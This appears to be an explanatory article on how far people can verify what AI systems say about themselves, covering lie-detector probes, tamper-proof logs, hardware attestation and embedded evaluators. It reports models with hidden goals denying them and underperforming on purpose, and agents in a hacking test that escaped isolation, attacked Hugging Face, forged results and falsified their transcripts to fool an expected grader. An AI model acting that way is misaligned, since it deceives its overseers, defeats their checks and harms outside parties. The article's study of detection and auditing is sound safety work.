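The remaining option is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they also work on sophisticated ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody could tell whether it had worked without some sophisticated lies to test it on. They also note that different lies may have no internal mechanism in common. A chess program can repeat the same kind of attack because its search keeps finding good moves, even though no part of the program represents that attack. If lies arise in a similar way, without a shared mechanism, a probe trained on some of them might not recognise the rest.

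### Training on many more lies

The research organisation FAR.AI got better results in October 2026 by training probes on far more data. Its paper *Telling FIBS* describes a dataset of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. Most of the lies contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as the result of a command, so the researchers could label them without separately checking what the model believed. Their probes were also more complex, combining activations from six layers and many tokens.

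In one test, agents had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something harmful as well. After each action, the researchers asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They inserted the answer "No", then "Yes", and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The probe also took much less compute to run. However, the agents had the harmful instructions in their context, so this test doesn't show whether a probe can find a goal that a model acquired in training.

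The researchers tested the probes on the seven kinds of organism from the AI Security Institute and one of their own. The most flexible probe had a median AUROC of 0.91, well above the 0.75 in the earlier study, although the two tests used somewhat different sets of answers. With its threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest answers, it caught a median of 40% of lies. A high AUROC did not guarantee a high hit rate. On an organism that secretly promotes itself, for example, the probe had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 17% of lies.

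The new organism recommends a fictional company called Bird Labs to business customers who ask about renting computer chips, but behaves normally for customers on the free plan. It tells both groups that it has no hidden goal. The probe flagged 94% of these denials to business customers and 2% to free customers, which is good evidence that the probe was responding to something other than the wording. But an auditor who questioned the model as a free customer would get a denial that the model might believe in that setting.

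The probe did worst on the maths organism, catching only 5% of its lies. *Telling FIBS* suggests that this organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks about it, even though it gives wrong answers on purpose. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which supports this explanation. If the explanation is right, some of the denials in the test weren't lies. But a researcher who excuses a detector's misses this way needs evidence about the model's belief that doesn't come from the detector, because otherwise no result could count against the detector.

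Asking the model can work about as well as using a probe. FAR.AI's researchers asked each model organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had the same median AUROC as the probe, 0.91, and caught 39% of lies at the same limit on false alarms. A model can answer "yes" after lying and still give "no" more probability than it would after an honest answer.

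In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their answers were to be correct. Low stated confidence was a strong indicator of deception, with AUROCs of up to 0.99 when the researchers had asked for a false answer and up to 0.89 when they hadn't. A judge that read the chain of thought decided which answers were deceptive, so this test too may have missed lies that didn't show in the reasoning.

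The method was weaker on models that other researchers had trained to answer wrongly whenever a message contained a trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models said their false answers were probably correct. Their answers alone can't show whether they were lying about their confidence as well, or whether the training had given them a reflex or a new belief.

### How much silence is worth

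Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* is that a detector will be one useful tool among many in an audit. It need not be very accurate, and it can be useful even if it detects misbehaviour in general rather than lying specifically. The *strong hope* is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

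Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model is lying or honest when it denies having a goal, and that the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 implies a hit rate of 2 × 0.65 − 0.95 = 35%. The detector then stays silent on 65% of lies and 95% of honest denials. After silence, the chance of a lie is

0.65 / (0.65 + 0.95) = 41%

The same calculation for a score of 0.82 gives a hit rate of 69% and a 25% chance of a lie after silence. The third row of this table uses the median hit rate of FAR.AI's probe:

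| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a lie after silence | Chance of a lie after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy 0.65 | 35% | 5% | 41% | 88% |
| Balanced accuracy 0.82 | 69% | 5% | 25% | 93% |
| Probe in *Telling FIBS* | 40% | 2% | 38% | 95% |
| Needed for a 95% claim | 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% |

For the 0.65 detector, the result depends little on the assumed false-alarm rate. The chance of a lie when the detector flags nothing would be 41% with no false alarms and 38% with 20% false alarms. As calculated earlier, a 95% claim requires a detector that misses at most one lie in 20, and none of these detectors comes close.

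Using two detectors together would help if they missed different lies. If the 0.65 and 0.82 detectors' misses were independent and neither flagged a statement, the chance that it was a lie would fall from 50% to 18%. But if a model doesn't represent its denial as false, several detectors may miss it for the same reason.

An auditor who starts with a 10% estimate that the model is lying would lower it to about 7% if the 0.65 detector flagged nothing, and to 3.5% if the 0.82 detector flagged nothing. The second figure meets the 5% limit, but mostly because the auditor was already 90% confident that the model was honest.

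These calculations also assume that a detector works as well in use as it did in tests. A capable model might recognise a test and make its lies easier to catch there than elsewhere. Cundy and Gleave found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) that training a model against a lie detector can make it more honest or better at evading the detector.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested fall far short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope is still plausible. FAR.AI's later results strengthen the case for the weak hope. A flag from the 0.65 detector multiplies the odds of a lie by seven, which would raise a 1% probability of lying to about 7%. That could justify a closer look at one model or one piece of work. Using such a detector on everything an agent does is harder, because even with a false-alarm rate of 1% per action,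 an honest agent that takes 100 actions will set off one false alarm on average.

Even a perfect lie detector would not find every hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that pursues a harmful goal without being aware of it. Such a model could honestly deny having the goal, so an auditor would have to look for evidence of the goal itself.

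## Who can independently check what an AI says about itself

A car buyer can't copy the seller's brain and examine it. An AI company can copy a model's weights, save every word the model writes and run it again on the same input. Almost any claim a model makes about itself therefore seems verifiable in principle. But the weights and many of the logs of the leading models are on the developers' own computers, so everyone else depends on the developer or on a checker whom the developer lets in. And some claims would be hard to settle even with full access:

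| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who has access | Does a method exist? | What an outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I ran this command" | A log that the computer keeps, out of the agent's reach | Whoever runs the computer | Yes | That the agent couldn't alter the log, and that its keeper hasn't either |
| "I am the model that was evaluated" | Proof that the weights and software now running match the ones in the test | The developer and the owner of the chips | Partly, on some recent chips | That the chips are sound, and that the match covers everything that affects behaviour |
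| "I have no hidden goal" | Evidence that rules out every such goal in every situation | The developer, and evaluators it admits | No | That the goal isn't one the tests would miss |

### A log the agent cannot edit

The computer that runs an AI agent's commands can record each one as it runs. If the agent can't write to that record, a programmer with access to it can check whether a command ran without judging whether the agent is honest.

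In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what the agents did.

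The agents worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. Their reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and commands, and to reject flags obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the agents still looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. Some broke out of their sealed environment and replaced part of the system that carries out commands. The transcript could then show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST".

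A transcript can't independently verify an agent's report if the agent can alter the transcript. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%). These falsifications were all small, obvious trials, and the steps for setting them up remained visible. METR could not rule out subtler ones designed to be harder to find.

Investigators can check a log against a record from another source. METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched its transcripts for the actions that had posted them. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Part of the gap came from resets that wiped recent entries.

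A log that is missing a tenth of an agent's commands can still show that the agent ran a particular command, if that command was recorded, but it can't verify the claim "I ran nothing else", because the missing tenth could include other commands. In October 2026, METR urged developers to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

### Proving which model answered

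A model usually can't find out whether it is the version that passed a safety test. It may just repeat its instructions, as Google's Gemini did when researchers told it that it was Qwen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

One such tool is *attestation*, cryptographic proof of which software ran. The evaluator first computes a fingerprint of the tested model's weights, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. Later, when a customer sends the model a question, the chip computes the fingerprint of whatever it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer can then check the signature and compare the two fingerprints without seeing the weights.

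Some recent Nvidia chips offer *confidential computing*, which can support claims about data without revealing the data. The Oxford group says this works today on a limited scale, for computations that aren't very sensitive.

With attestation, the customer has to trust the chip instead of the developer's word. The group's longer report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), warns that the hardware may contain a way around the controls. A thorough check might therefore have to start at the chip factory.

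A match also cannot verify parts of the system that the fingerprint leaves out. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, was available to the public, but OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test. A fingerprint of the weights alone would be the same with the filters on or off.

Even an identical system may behave differently outside the test. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, had to tell test conversations from real ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Attestation can show that the customer has the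 model that passed, but not how well the test predicts the model's behavior in use.

### Why nobody can prove that a model has no hidden goal

A country can prove that it has an AI capability by using it. Proving that it lacks the capability is much harder, because it has to give others reason to believe that it isn't hiding it. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. The same asymmetry applies when a model denies having a hidden goal. One clear case of the model pursuing the goal would refute the denial, but no number of runs without such a case would prove it true.

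If a hidden goal affects a model's behaviour in one situation in 10,000, an evaluator who tests 10,000 random situations still has a 37% chance of never encountering that behaviour. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 situations, and the evaluator also has to recognise the behaviour when it occurs.

More testing doesn't help if the model can recognise tests. Suppose half of all models with hidden goals would behave well in every test. A spotless record, however long, can then rule out only the other half. An evaluator who starts with even odds that a model has a hidden goal can never be more than 67% sure that it doesn't.

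Harack and colleagues describe three ways arms inspectors deal with negative claims. Inspectors concentrate on what a country has declared, because a declaration can be wrong in specific ways. They also look elsewhere for omissions and contradictions. Finally, they can exploit the limited supply of a necessary resource. If a developer owns 10,000 chips and can account for the use of 9,900, at most 100 were free for a secret project, unless it has chips that nobody knows about.

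Counting chips could support a developer's claim that it did not secretly train a large model, but there is no comparable total for checking a model's goals. An evaluator with full access can copy every weight, but nobody knows how to derive a complete list of the model's goals from them. Lie detectors don't solve this problem, because they miss too many lies and a model might sincerely deny a goal it has.

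Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has begun work on some narrower claims. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let it assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
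- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it in use inside OpenAI.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo can investigate these claims because each concerns particular records, tests or monitoring systems. If all four are true, a hidden goal is less likely. But a goal could arise by accident even if training gave no incentive for it, and it might affect behaviour only in a situation that neither the tests nor OpenAI's staff had produced.

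### Checking secrets without revealing them

When a developer refuses an inspection, an outsider often can't tell whether it is hiding misconduct or protecting legitimate secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security. An inspector who visits a military base to check its nuclear weapons may also learn how to attack it. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose how his regime protected itself. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have needed information about civilian biotechnology companies, possibly including trade secrets.

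The tradeoff between verification and secrecy disappears if a check reveals only whether the claim is true. An online essay, *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, argues that engineers can build machinery to do this. The machinery would have full access to the secrets but report only the answer, and both sides would examine its design beforehand. One example in the essay is a method for inspecting nuclear warheads that Princeton researchers demonstrated in 2014. The inspector passes neutrons through a warhead he accepts as genuine and through the one he is checking. This lets him establish that the two are identical without measuring the secret design of either.

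The essay's AI example is a hypothetical cloud company that promises not to train models on its customers' data. A purpose-built machine would examine the company's training data and saved models and report only whether the company had kept its promise. The essay argues that once such a machine exists and has been shown to protect the company's secrets, refusing to use it amounts to admitting that the company broke its promise.

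This unravelling argument works only if honest companies can use the check cheaply and safely. One commenter on the essay says that a sufficiently paranoid organisation will see any outside access as a security risk. If every dishonest company refused and so did one honest company in five, a refusal would be five times as likely from a dishonest company as from an honest one. That would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove dishonesty.

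According to the essay, a company could defeat this check by showing the machine harmless files and training on others. The verifier would therefore need to know where the company's AI hardware is and where the company creates and keeps its data. The warhead test has the same weakness, since it is useless if the reference warhead is fake.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to the essay, they can handle small amounts of data that an algorithm can interpret and that the parties already know to be authentic. A cryptocurrency exchange can use related methods to show that it holds its customers' money without publishing their balances. Another commenter doubts that such a proof is practical for the cloud company's promise, because there is too much data.

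Harack and colleagues think that hardware could eventually do much of this checking. They think countries can't yet verify each other's compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort could make this possible. One scheme would put special-purpose verification devices in data centres and create a separate data centre that both sides had verified, where programs could analyse secret data without exposing it.

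Even a perfect technical check can verify only what someone has managed to express in code. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that technical verification methods rest on unexamined assumptions about how to translate governance problems into computations. Dishonest developers can exploit the loopholes this leaves. For example, the cloud company's machine might correctly report that no customer's file was in the training data, even though the company had trained on summaries of those files. The report would be true but would mislead customers as badly as a palter would.

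Konrad and colleagues similarly argue that looking inside a model to learn how it works doesn't settle whether a hospital should use it for a particular task. They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazard information inside a model and how well its output reflected that information. They would approve each use separately, subject to independent checks, monitoring after release and a procedure for withdrawing approval. Medical boards license surgeons in much the same way, based on exams and results rather than a theory of how each surgeon thinks.

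That approach suits the hospital, which can count the model's mistakes on one kind of task. It offers less protection against a hidden goal, because monitoring might record nothing unusual until the harm was done.

### Six days at OpenAI

Until such machinery exists, outsiders have to rely on people the developer lets in. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what they can learn and what the developer can withhold. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days in July and August 2026.

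OpenAI had planned for two days and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out how incomplete this selection was, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. METR says that it substantially revised its findings as a result. An investigator who had accepted the first selection would have relied only on the evidence OpenAI had picked out.

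OpenAI said it had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, so the investigators couldn't question it. They also had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't search its systems themselves. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

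METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It isn't short of money, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it needs companies to keep giving it access. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the report notes any missing information that is important to its conclusions.

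A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report criticised OpenAI for imposing these terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. METR wants investigations to go further and has proposed that outsiders trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

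The three investigators also had far more text than they could read. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies by Sol but wasn't confident it would have caught them.

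Anthropic similarly used Claude models to make the ratings for its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. The index estimates the extent to which Claude models lead the company's AI research. If the models tend to overrate Claude's contribution, more ratings from them won't correct the error. A better check would be for outside researchers to rate a random sample of the same work, as engineering colleges in Gujarat did when they repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.

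METR, an outside organization, reviewed some of Anthropic's other claims about automated research in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a survey on the use of its models, but gave the public only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of the underlying evidence through other work with the company. Readers have to rely on METR to judge whether the summaries are fair.

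### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic acted on its pledge in October. It gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams have, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories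 agreed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as UA.News also reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

These researchers can investigate things that Anthropic didn't think to show them or would have preferred not to. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish. A favourable report from that level is weaker evidence, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

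Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could do honest work, but readers can't easily rule out that it softened its reports to protect the partnership.

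OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

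Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide much less than the employee-like access Altman promised. They are short, limit whom the evaluators can talk to, and don't cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

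Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three of them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, as CNBC reported in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, an evaluator can conclude little from hearing no complaints.

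Outside checks have been most conclusive when they found something wrong. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. If they had found none, the test would have shown only that two people failed to beat the system in three weeks.

In all these cases the developer agreed to the check and could have refused. A law can take away that choice, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. But the law in Gujarat required audits too, and they were unreliable when factories chose and paid their own auditors. Mandatory audits of AI developers may be unreliable for the same reason if developers can choose and pay their auditors.
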